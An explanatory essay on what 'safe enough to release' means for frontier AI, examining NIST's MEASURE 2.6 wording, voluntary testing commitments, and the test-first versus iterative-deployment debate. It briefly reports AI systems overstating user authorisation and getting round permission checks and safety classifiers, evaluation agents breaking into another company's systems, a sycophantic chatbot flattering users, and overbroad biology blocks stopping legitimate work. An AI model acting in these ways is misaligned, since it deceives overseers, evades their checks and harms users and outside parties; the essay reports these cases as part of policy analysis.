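# Testing frontier AI before release and what "demonstrated to be safe" should mean

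## What does it mean to call an AI product safe enough to release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build these models. A company releases a model when it offers it to the public through an app or programming interface or, as some companies do, publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training) for anyone to download. Companies usually run safety tests before release and describe the results in a system card, also called a model card, which can exceed 200 pages.

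Companies usually release an AI product with a safety claim, a public statement that the product is safe or that some named risk is low enough to go ahead. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model it had made safe for general use. Two days before the model GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Neither company meant that nothing could go wrong. Their meaning depends on what happens to a model before outsiders can use it, and on what engineers in older industries mean by "safe".

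### From training to release, and after

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data, much of it text from the internet. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that behaves more or less as its developer wants. Along the way, the developer saves copies called checkpoints, or "snapshots" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training. It bases its final judgement on the release candidate, the version it intends to ship, and on the trend across earlier snapshots. Testers also use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. A test result applies only to the version tested, and several of the biology scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, not the finished model.

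Employees often use a model before the public does, which is called internal deployment, and this use can involve serious work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers with large software migrations during prerelease testing. Some models stay internal for some time. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post from August 2026, Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July was "Model 2", an internal-only model slightly stronger overall than anything the company had released. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) therefore covers unreleased models and has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment.

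Harm can start before release. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, and restarted one large training run only on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability.

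Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house and gave versions of the model to outside testers, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic also makes the release decision itself. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it.

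The system card comes out with the model, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the uptake of model and system cards as uneven. It also finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and how it behaves. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers, smaller programs that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI also amended Astra's system card on September 22 and 29, within four weeks of release (OpenAI, 2026). The second amendment added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so by then the same model was powering a rather different product.

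Most large developers plan to test at several of these stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve company policies, nine of which specify when or how often the developer will test, typically during training and before and after deployment.

### Safe means that the remaining risk is tolerable

Engineers long ago agreed on a meaning of "safe" that differs from the everyday one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international technical standards, publish a guide for drafting standards that involve safety. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

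People often quote the older wording from ISO/IEC (1990), "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and a variant remains in the *safety* entry of Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. The catalogue entry for BSI's *PD ISO/IEC GUIDE 51:2014* (2014), the British publication of the guide, lists the 2014 text as the latest edition. The difference in wording matters little because the 2014 edition treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms.

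More hangs on the terms underneath. For ISO/IEC, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after the maker has taken measures to reduce it. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Writers on AI often speak instead of risk tolerance, the level of residual risk that the person or body deciding is willing to accept. Either way, "safe" expresses a comparison:

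residual risk ≤ risk tolerance

To call an AI product safe enough to release is to claim that its risk is no greater than an acceptable level. A company that describes its tests and safeguards gives some information about the risk, but nobody can check the claim until the company also states what level of risk it considers acceptable.

ISO/IEC add that every product carries some residual risk, and that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise dropping the word where possible and naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". An AI company could easily follow this advice by saying that its coding assistant "asks before it deletes files", which tells a customer more than calling it "safe".

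The definition is harder to apply to frontier AI when deciding whose tolerance counts. ISO/IEC appeal to the values of society, but society has not settled on a tolerable probability that a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, so developers have mostly set the level themselves, and they also change it. Anthropic once promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not contain that promise. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

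The reasoning has some force, but it doesn't show that a product is safe enough to release. A release could be the best choice open to a company in a race and still carry more risk than the people exposed to it would accept. ISO/IEC let drafters weigh cost and what is achievable when they decide what is tolerable, but they don't list competitors' behaviour among the grounds.

### A coding agent, and how to test one

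Suppose a company builds a coding agent on a new frontier model and sells it by subscription. When a customer types in a task, the agent reads and edits the customer's files, runs commands on the customer's computer, looks at the output and continues until the task is finished. Those commands can install software, delete folders or contact other machines. The company has trained the model to refuse requests for attack tools, put a filter in front of it, and set the agent to ask permission before running certain commands.

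A customer might use this agent to break into someone else's systems. An outsider might plant instructions in a file that the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection. Or the agent might do damage that nobody intended. Anthropic found rare cases of this last kind while monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1. The model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised, and very rarely launched helper agents with the checks switched off. It also worked around safety classifiers. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Together they made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. At a rate just below that, a product that handles a million outputs a day would still produce nearly a hundred such cases daily.

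A *capability evaluation* tests what harmful things a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. For the coding agent, testers might give the model programs with known security flaws and count how often it writes a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. OpenAI ran this kind of test on Astra, which scored 100% on a public benchmark. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then built a second test from 20 more recent serious flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

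A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits hold up under attack. Here testers ask the coding agent for the same exploit and, when it refuses, try to persuade or trick it into complying, which is called jailbreaking. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the product, the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse would still have had to pass the filters behind the model.

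*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools and extra training to try to bring out a model's full ability. The coding agent's model may fail to produce an exploit with one try and no way to run its code, but succeed with twenty tries and a debugger. Refusals can also hide ability. Anthropic found that they lowered scores in some of its biology tests, so it used the helpful-only version there. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared address elicitation.

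### Four statements that people run together

**"We tested it"** is the easiest statement to support, because it requires only a record that the tests took place. It would be true even if the model had failed them all. Anthropic writes on its *Voluntary commitments* page that "we conduct thorough testing" before releasing new models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic executive Dianne Penn lists the testing for Fable 5: internal evaluations, internal red-teaming (staff playing the attacker) and adversarial testing by outsiders.

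**"It lacks the dangerous ability."** This claim requires test results, a threshold to compare them against, and elicitation good enough that failing a test means the model lacks the ability. For example, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It based this conclusion on expert red-teaming, a planning exercise and automated tests, cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and said it held the conclusion with some uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the same conclusion about the successor model but complains that Anthropic never specified what higher score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because an outsider can see that the scores are rising but cannot tell how close they are to changing the conclusion.

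For some products, a company can no longer say that the product lacks dangerous abilities. If a coding agent runs on a model like Astra, it is able to attack well-protected systems, and the company has to give another reason why it is safe enough to release.

**"Our safeguards hold"** replaces the second statement when that one fails. It still requires more evidence, because the company needs capability evaluations to know what it must block and must also account for attackers who have not tried yet. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people looked.

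Safeguards can also change or lapse while the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work, but kept them for riskier areas such as virology. The change may well have been sensible, but a statement about the June safeguards no longer described the product in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier, and revised a past risk rating for the worse. ISO/IEC rank protective devices below inherently safe design for much the same reason, because experience has shown that even well-designed guards fail or people get round them.

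**"The remaining risk is acceptable."** Only this statement compares the risk with what is tolerable, as the definition of safety requires, so it seems to be what the US standards agency NIST's phrase "demonstrated to be safe" calls for. To support it, the company has to estimate how likely the harm is with the safeguards in place, how bad it would be and how many people are exposed, and then compare the result with a stated tolerance. Test results inform that estimate, but they can't replace the argument that the risk is acceptable. Engineers call that argument a safety case when it is written out in full with its evidence.

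A long safety argument can still fail to support its conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on non-public material from the company, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR criticised the rigour of the argument and the reading of the test results, so the risk may still be low even though the case for calling it low was weak.

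The coding agent's maker could have the same problem even with excellent data. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes files in one test task out of ten thousand. The test counts any such deletion as one failure, though losing files from a customer's practice project would be a nuisance and losing the only copy of a hospital's appointment records would be a disaster.

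## Does "demonstrated to be safe" require testing before release?

The phrase "demonstrated to be safe" comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. Its central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes under four functions: govern (setting rules and responsibilities), map (working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (testing the system) and manage (deciding what to do about the risks). The safety outcome is MEASURE 2.6.

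In MEASURE 2.6, NIST calls for regular evaluation for safety risks. It also says that the "AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe", that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, especially when made to operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. Safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and the speed of response to failures.

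Most readers would take "demonstrated to be safe" to mean that somebody tests the system and the organisation deploys it only if it passes, and NIST very probably meant the same. But a company could release a product with hardly any prior testing and still argue that it had followed MEASURE 2.6, because NIST left most of the practical questions open.

### How NIST arrived at the wording

NIST published two drafts for comment in 2022. The consulting firm Avanade sent back an annotated copy of the initial draft, dated 17 March. That draft lists safety alongside accuracy, privacy and bias among the qualities for organisations to measure. It does not contain the phrase "demonstrated to be safe".

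It first appears in the second draft, of 18 August, which Avanade also annotated. Outcome MEASURE 2.5 in that draft reads "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe". A deployed product is already in use, so an organisation could apparently release it first and demonstrate its safety later. NIST can't have intended quite that, because the same draft includes a general statement that AI systems "should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation". The final framework keeps that sentence word for word.

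In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five researchers affiliated with the university warned that the draft's wording could imply that nobody needs to test for safety before deployment. They proposed "The product to be deployed" instead, and NIST wrote "The AI system to be deployed" in the final text.

The close match doesn't prove that the letter caused the change. NIST made the same edit to the neighbouring outcome on validity and reliability, which the Berkeley researchers had not mentioned, so NIST may have been correcting the whole list. It also added the clause about risk tolerance, which the second draft lacked.

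NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists more than seventy organisations and individuals, and several prominent ones had other concerns. DeepMind's *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft* does not discuss the phrase but criticises the draft's definition of a safe system for ignoring the trade-off between risks and benefits. Amazon Web Services wanted NIST to acknowledge that some measurements may not be worth their cost when a use is low-risk. CSET (2022), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought NIST's companion guide, the Playbook, gave too little practical direction.

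The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, had commented on the initial draft, asking for clear guidance on the more basic question of when an organisation should stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it. Its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST’s AI RMF* (2023) still welcomed the finished framework, calling it "a global public good".

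### What MEASURE 2.6 leaves open

A requirement to test before release must specify when the test happens, who runs it, what method and threshold apply, and what happens if the product fails. Suppose the maker of the coding agent described earlier is in a hurry and wants to tell customers that it follows MEASURE 2.6.

Because "regularly" sets no starting date, the company could launch the agent, first evaluate it ten weeks later, repeat the evaluation every quarter, and truthfully call its evaluations regular. The words "to be deployed" are harder to get around because they describe a system that has not been released yet. Even so, the company could give the agent to a few thousand customers and treat their experience as its demonstration of safety for the wider launch. NIST does not say in MEASURE 2.6 whether that smaller launch already counts as deployment.

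The framework's structure gives the company more freedom over when to test. NIST lets organisations choose among the outcomes and perform the functions "in any order across the AI lifecycle". Avanade's reviewer found this odd and suggested that NIST recommend an order and let organisations adjust it. NIST also describes an initial "go/no-go decision", made after mapping, about whether to design, develop or deploy a system. Organisations that proceed should then measure and manage the risks. Taken literally, this lets an organisation decide to deploy before measuring any risks, although NIST includes another decision about deployment in MANAGE 1.1.

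"Is demonstrated" leaves out who must demonstrate the agent's safety and to whom, so the company can do the testing itself and demonstrate safety only to itself. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST wants assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or independent assessors". Because of the "and/or", engineers from another team at the company would be enough.

NIST supported independent review a little more firmly in its drafts than in its final version. The initial draft recommended that "ideally" an independent third party, or experts who had not built the system, should judge whether the system's benefits outweighed its risks. NIST wrote in the second draft that independent review "improves the effectiveness of testing", and in the final version that processes for independent review "can improve" it. The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, wanted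 communities affected by AI to be key decision-makers. Under NIST's final text, organisations consult these communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so consultation depends on how much risk the organisation chooses to accept.

NIST does not name a method for demonstrating safety, although the word "demonstrated" suggests a demand for proof. Other outcomes in its framework help somewhat, because under them organisations should document their test sets, metrics and tools, and show how a system performs in conditions similar to those where people will use it. If the company tested its agent only on small practice projects while customers connected it to live servers, it would struggle to show this. NIST does not specify how similar the conditions must be. It acknowledges in the framework's opening section that experts lack consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure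 AI risk.

Two of the metrics in MEASURE 2.6, real-time monitoring and response times, also relate to what happens after launch. A company can rehearse its response to an incident beforehand, but it learns its actual response times only when customers have real incidents. A reader who wants permission to test later could see this as some support.

The threshold is the risk tolerance, which organisations determine and document for themselves under MAP 1.5. The Berkeley researchers quoted with approval NIST's statement that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", since the right level depends on context and regulation. That is reasonable, but NIST also lets organisations set the level after they have seen the results. If an agent wrongly deletes files in one task out of ten thousand, the company can write down a tolerance of one in five thousand and report that the residual risk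 is within it. The company would then meet the literal condition without having learned whether its customers would accept the risk.

MEASURE 2.6 also sets no consequence for failure. MANAGE 1.1 leaves the organisation to decide whether deployment should proceed, and MANAGE 1.3 lists "accepting" a high-priority risk as a possible response. The organisation could therefore find a serious problem, document it, accept it and launch on schedule.

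A firmer passage in the framework's opening section says that where catastrophic risks are present, or severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has the risks under control. The Berkeley researchers had asked NIST to keep this passage from the second draft, and NIST did. It partly provides the guidance that the Future of Life Institute wanted, but it covers only the most serious cases, and the organisation itself decides whether its case qualifies. NIST does not inspect that decision, and a company can ignore the framework without penalty unless a contract or statute refers to it.

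On any fair reading of the surrounding text, the phrase requires testing before deployment. A company that claimed to have followed MEASURE 2.6 without testing anything would be misdescribing it. If its own staff had done very little testing, against a limit the company wrote afterwards, it would have a weak but arguable defence. Customers therefore learn little about prior testing if a developer says only that it follows the framework.

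### Why a general framework leaves things out

NIST wrote the framework for every kind of AI system, from spam filters to self-driving trucks, so no single test could suit all of them. Amazon Web Services argued that "a one-size-fits-all approach is unlikely to be effective", and Avanade's reviewer said that an autonomous truck probably does not need regular privacy reviews. DeepMind favoured flexible, voluntary standards because it thought that the field was too immature in many areas for well-designed regulation, and that voluntary norms could become legal requirements later if needed.

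On this view, a reader should look for the details in the documents around the framework. The Playbook has a chapter for each function, and in NIST's *Measure* the commentary on MEASURE 2.6 is much more explicit about timing. It describes AI systems that may endanger life, health, property or the environment as "tested thoroughly prior to deployment". The suggested actions include running simulations before testing a system in live use, pushing the system beyond its known limits, and recreating the conditions of past incidents and near-misses. They also include chaos engineering, or deliberately causing failures to see how a system copes. For the coding agent, that could mean cutting the connection to the permission service mid-task and watching whether the agent stops or carries on without permission.

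NIST also publishes profiles that adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. Its generative AI profile, published in July 2024, adds actions under MEASURE 2.6 that suit a frontier model better, such as checking how a system handles requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and testing whether people can get around its safety measures. NIST warns in the profile that the tests available before deployment may be inadequate or a poor match for real use. NIST (2025) has also outlined a separate standard on testing and evaluation, meant to help practitioners design an approach for a specific system. Even that standard would be an overarching framework, used alongside international standards on AI testing.

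This reply is convincing about method, since a sentence in a general framework should not list the tests for a coding agent. It also explains why NIST gave no number for the tolerable risk. It does much less to explain why NIST did not say who should run the tests or what should happen after a failure, because rules on those points need not depend on the technology. The makers of a spam filter and a coding agent can both write down the pass mark before testing, with almost no effort.

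The Playbook does not require testing either, since it is as voluntary as the framework and organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. One of its suggested questions for documenting MEASURE 2.6 is "What testing, if any, has the entity conducted". A company that had done none could answer fully and honestly by saying so. CSET had found this weakness in the draft Playbook, where most of the documentation questions were about whether, or how far, an organisation had done something and gave no guidance on how to do it.

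### Other promises to test

Four other texts deal with testing AI before release. In October 2022, the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or access to services. In July 2023, it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

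| Text | When | By whom | Method | Threshold | If the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Before deployment, with monitoring afterwards | The developer, with independent evaluation as well | Automated and human-led tests in conditions that mirror real use | Safe and effective for the intended use, with existing human performance as a baseline | The options must include not deploying the system or withdrawing it |
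| White House commitments (2023) | Before release, according to the announcement | Company staff and outside experts | Red-teaming for biological, chemical, cyber and societal risks, among others | None | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | At several points, in particular before deployment | The developer and independent outside testers | A mix of methods, including red-teaming | No "unreasonable risks" | The developer should reduce the risks it finds |
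| Seoul commitments (2024) | Before deployment, and "as appropriate" before and during training | The company, with outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | Risk assessment covering capabilities, context and safeguards | Limits that the company sets in advance | The company does not develop or deploy the model if it cannot keep the risk below the limit |

The Blueprint comes closest to answering all five questions. It is also the text that uses NIST's verb, asking for testing and monitoring that "demonstrate" that systems are safe and effective. Perhaps it could be this clear because it was not binding. A notice at the front states that it is not US government policy.

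The White House commitments have a gap much like the one in NIST's second draft. The announcement promised testing before release, but in the commitments themselves the companies agreed to develop a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases". Such testing would normally come before release, though the text does not strictly require that. The companies also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, but they did not say what result would stop a launch.

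The Seoul signatories went furthest in specifying consequences. They agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They choose their own thresholds, as organisations do under MEASURE 2.6, but they have to choose them beforehand, so a company that moves its limit after a bad result has to do so publicly.

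The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025, but remains in an archive. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Anthropic removed them from its website in early 2025, then said after press reports that it still stood by them. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary scheme for companies to report how they apply the G7 code.

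The Seoul commitments led many developers to publish safety policies, but signatories can revise those policies. Anthropic signed in Seoul and later dropped its promise on absolute risk, which seems hard to reconcile with a pledge not to deploy models whose risk exceeds a threshold.

NIST is also revising its framework, according to a notice on its website, and plans to update the Playbook afterward. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those subjects appears in MEASURE 2.6, so its safety wording could survive unchanged. The 2023 text remains current for now.

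### A version that answers the five questions

If NIST wanted MEASURE 2.6 to require prior testing beyond dispute, it could write something like this:

> Before each new kind of use begins, assessors who did not build the AI system, and whose pay does not depend on its release, test the version that people will use. They test it in conditions like those of the intended use and under deliberate attack. Before testing starts, the organisation publishes the harms it will test for, its methods, and the highest residual risk it will accept for each harm. If the NIST profile for that type of system sets a limit, the organisation's limit may not be looser. The use begins only if the assessors confirm in writing that every risk is within its limit. The organisation repeats this process after any change that could raise a risk, and suspends the use if a risk exceeds its limit.

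The maker of the coding agent would now have to state in advance how often the agent may delete the wrong files, probably with a stricter limit for hospital records than for practice projects. It could not count a launch to a few thousand customers as the test, because that launch would itself be a new kind of use. It could still choose a generous limit wherever no profile sets one, but customers and critics would see that limit before the results came in.

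Under the stricter wording, a small firm selling a timetable tool to schools would have to pay independent assessors for protection that hardly anyone needs. Amazon Web Services' objection is strong in such cases. NIST could meet most of it by applying the stricter wording only to systems that may endanger life, health, property or the environment, which the Playbook already singles out for thorough testing.

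Companies would also lose the freedom to weigh benefits after seeing the test results, which DeepMind's comment suggests they would miss. If the agent turned out to be slightly riskier than its published limit but extremely good at finding security flaws in hospital software, the current framework would let the company accept the extra risk and explain why. Under the rewrite, the company would have to publish a new limit and test again while the hospitals waited. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, because a company that finds a hole in its filter on a Friday evening should not have to leave it open until the assessors are free. Companies would be tempted to stretch that exception.

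The rewrite's greatest drawback concerns risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. MEASURE 1.1 lets an organisation document such risks and carry on. Under the rewrite, the assessors could not confirm that the risk was within its limit, so the product would remain unreleased, possibly for years. That would be absurd for most software, but it seems reasonable for an agent that can break into well-protected systems, because a company that cannot estimate the risk of serious harm has not demonstrated that the product is safe.

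## Why test before release, and what can only be learned after it?

People disagree about how much testing is worth delaying a release for. Some want developers to show that a product is safe before any customer can use it. OpenAI argues that companies discover many of a product's faults only when people use it, so they should release carefully and correct mistakes as they go. Both sides can cite a ChatGPT update from April 2025. It did well in most of its tests, but OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after launch.

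### The flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could tell something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

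A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an unusually frank account of the testing. Automated tests on fixed sets of questions had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who chat with each new model before launch said that it felt slightly off, though its tone and style bothered them more than sycophancy did. OpenAI launched it on the strength of the automated tests and the A/B test. None of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

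The A/B test was misleading here. OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the resulting model partly by whether users gave it a thumbs-up. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated and A/B test results more weight than the concerns of people who had noticed something wrong.

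OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also warned that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

Supporters of testing first can argue that a sycophancy test would have been easy to write and would probably have stopped the launch, while supporters of learning from use can argue that two days of ordinary use exposed what the tests had missed. The episode ended quickly because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and had the old version ready, but many releases are harder to undo.

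### Why some people want proof first

If a company releases a faulty product, people keep using it while the company notices the fault, understands it and replaces the product. Even four days, which is fast for all that, is a long time for someone in a mental health crisis whose chatbot agrees with everything they say. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that "like drugs, chatbots must undergo pre-deployment testing" for increased suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness, escalating crises and "other known harms". It was signed by 313 organisations and more than 900 individuals, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

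The word "known" limits this demand, because a developer could meet it without showing that its chatbot is safe against dangers nobody has thought of. The developer would still have to test for sycophancy, since the signatories elsewhere list "sycophantic validation" among the ways an AI can make people dependent on it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has asked for something broader since 2023, when he told the US Senate that testing before release was his most urgent suggestion for AI policy. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he says this "preflight testing" would cover models that companies deploy at large scale, and would ideally be mandatory, transparent and independent. It would weigh risks and benefits as the US drug regulator does, so a model with some serious risks could pass if it did enough good. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since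 backed a version of the idea.

Tests often end without a clear answer, and what happens next depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove that a product is dangerous, an unclear result lets it go on sale. Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) would reverse this for the most advanced systems by barring release unless the developer proves that its system is safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. Independent auditors could block a release, and smaller developers would face lighter rules. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack abilities in its coming model Astra, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Institute's rule, a developer in that position would have to do more work before release. OpenAI also thought more work was needed and expanded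 its testing, although no such rule required it to.

Proof of safety is most needed when a developer publishes a model's weights. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed an open model for more safety tests, he wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. The developer also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost of removing them at as little as $200. If OpenAI had published the weights of the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, it would have learned about the fault just as fast but could have done almost nothing about the copies.

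Consent is also a problem. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and so did not announce it in advance, which meant that someone who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice had no reason to suspect it had changed. OpenAI has since planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users try them before launch. That seems a good way to get consent from users, but it doesn't get consent from outsiders, such as the owner of a server that a customer's coding agent breaks into.

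The last argument for testing before release is that once customers have built their work around a product and the company's income depends on it, the company has more reason to explain a fault away. OpenAI acted within days in the GPT-4o episode, which is evidence against this. But OpenAI lost little by going back to a version customers already knew, while a company whose only product is a coding agent with no earlier version would have to switch it off.

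### What only use reveals

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the fullest opposing case. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive in a sudden jump. A developer who expects a jump can only practise for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they need. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this iterative deployment, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

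The argument depends on the next system being similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI accepts that they may not, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive". A new model that can attack well-protected systems when its predecessor could not is a fairly hard case for the theory, because the predecessor's clean record is little evidence about the new ability. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, has also objected to the history, saying that the caution over GPT-2 was justified at the time and entirely consistent with iterative deployment.

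The evidence that developers learn from releasing a model is stronger than the theoretical argument that they should. Two years after it began giving outside developers access to its models, including GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. After the GPT-4o episode, it said that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. Testing the model could not have revealed this, because the change was in how people used it.

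OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more recent example. OpenAI let some employees use a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods, and monitored what happened. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. Then it restored limited access. It found that a model that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real work, so the lessons from use had improved the testing.

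Some faults also appear only when many copies run together. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that tests of a single agent cannot always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. The maker of our coding agent might test it one copy at a time, then sell it to a customer who runs fifty copies on the same files.

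Tests miss some faults, but this justifies releasing sooner to learn from use only when the faults do limited damage and the company can correct them in time. The Centre for Future Generations agrees that testing before release misses things. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, and people got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its launch. The Centre concludes that governments should step in even earlier and decide which systems are too risky to develop at all.

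### What delay costs

Waiting does harm too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that AI is already helping to find medical treatments and defend against cyberattacks. A hospital that could have used the coding agent to find holes in its software stays exposed while the agent is being tested, and releasing the agent later won't undo a break-in that happens during those weeks.

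OpenAI also argues there that competition "drives progress", and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Critics of regulation go further and warn that it could stifle innovation, as Revell (2026) reports in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*. Competition with China is a large part of that debate.

AI developers do not always pause when a rival does. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on models while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had allowed for competitive pressure when it revised its safety policy in April 2025. It said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm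 that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

The argument about rivals is a good objection to one company waiting alone, because its customers may move to a less careful competitor. It is a much weaker objection to a law that makes every company wait. A national law would not make foreign competitors wait, however, so the worry about China remains, at least for models that Chinese companies can match.

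### Releasing in stages

In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. The Future of Life Institute wants monitoring after release as well as proof before it, and OpenAI calls tests before deployment "essential". Both positions are compatible with a staged release, in which a company tests the product, gives it to a small group and fixes what goes wrong before letting more people in. OpenAI says that for riskier models it may limit access to trusted users, confine the model to a restricted environment, or keep the model to itself and release only the tools it has developed.

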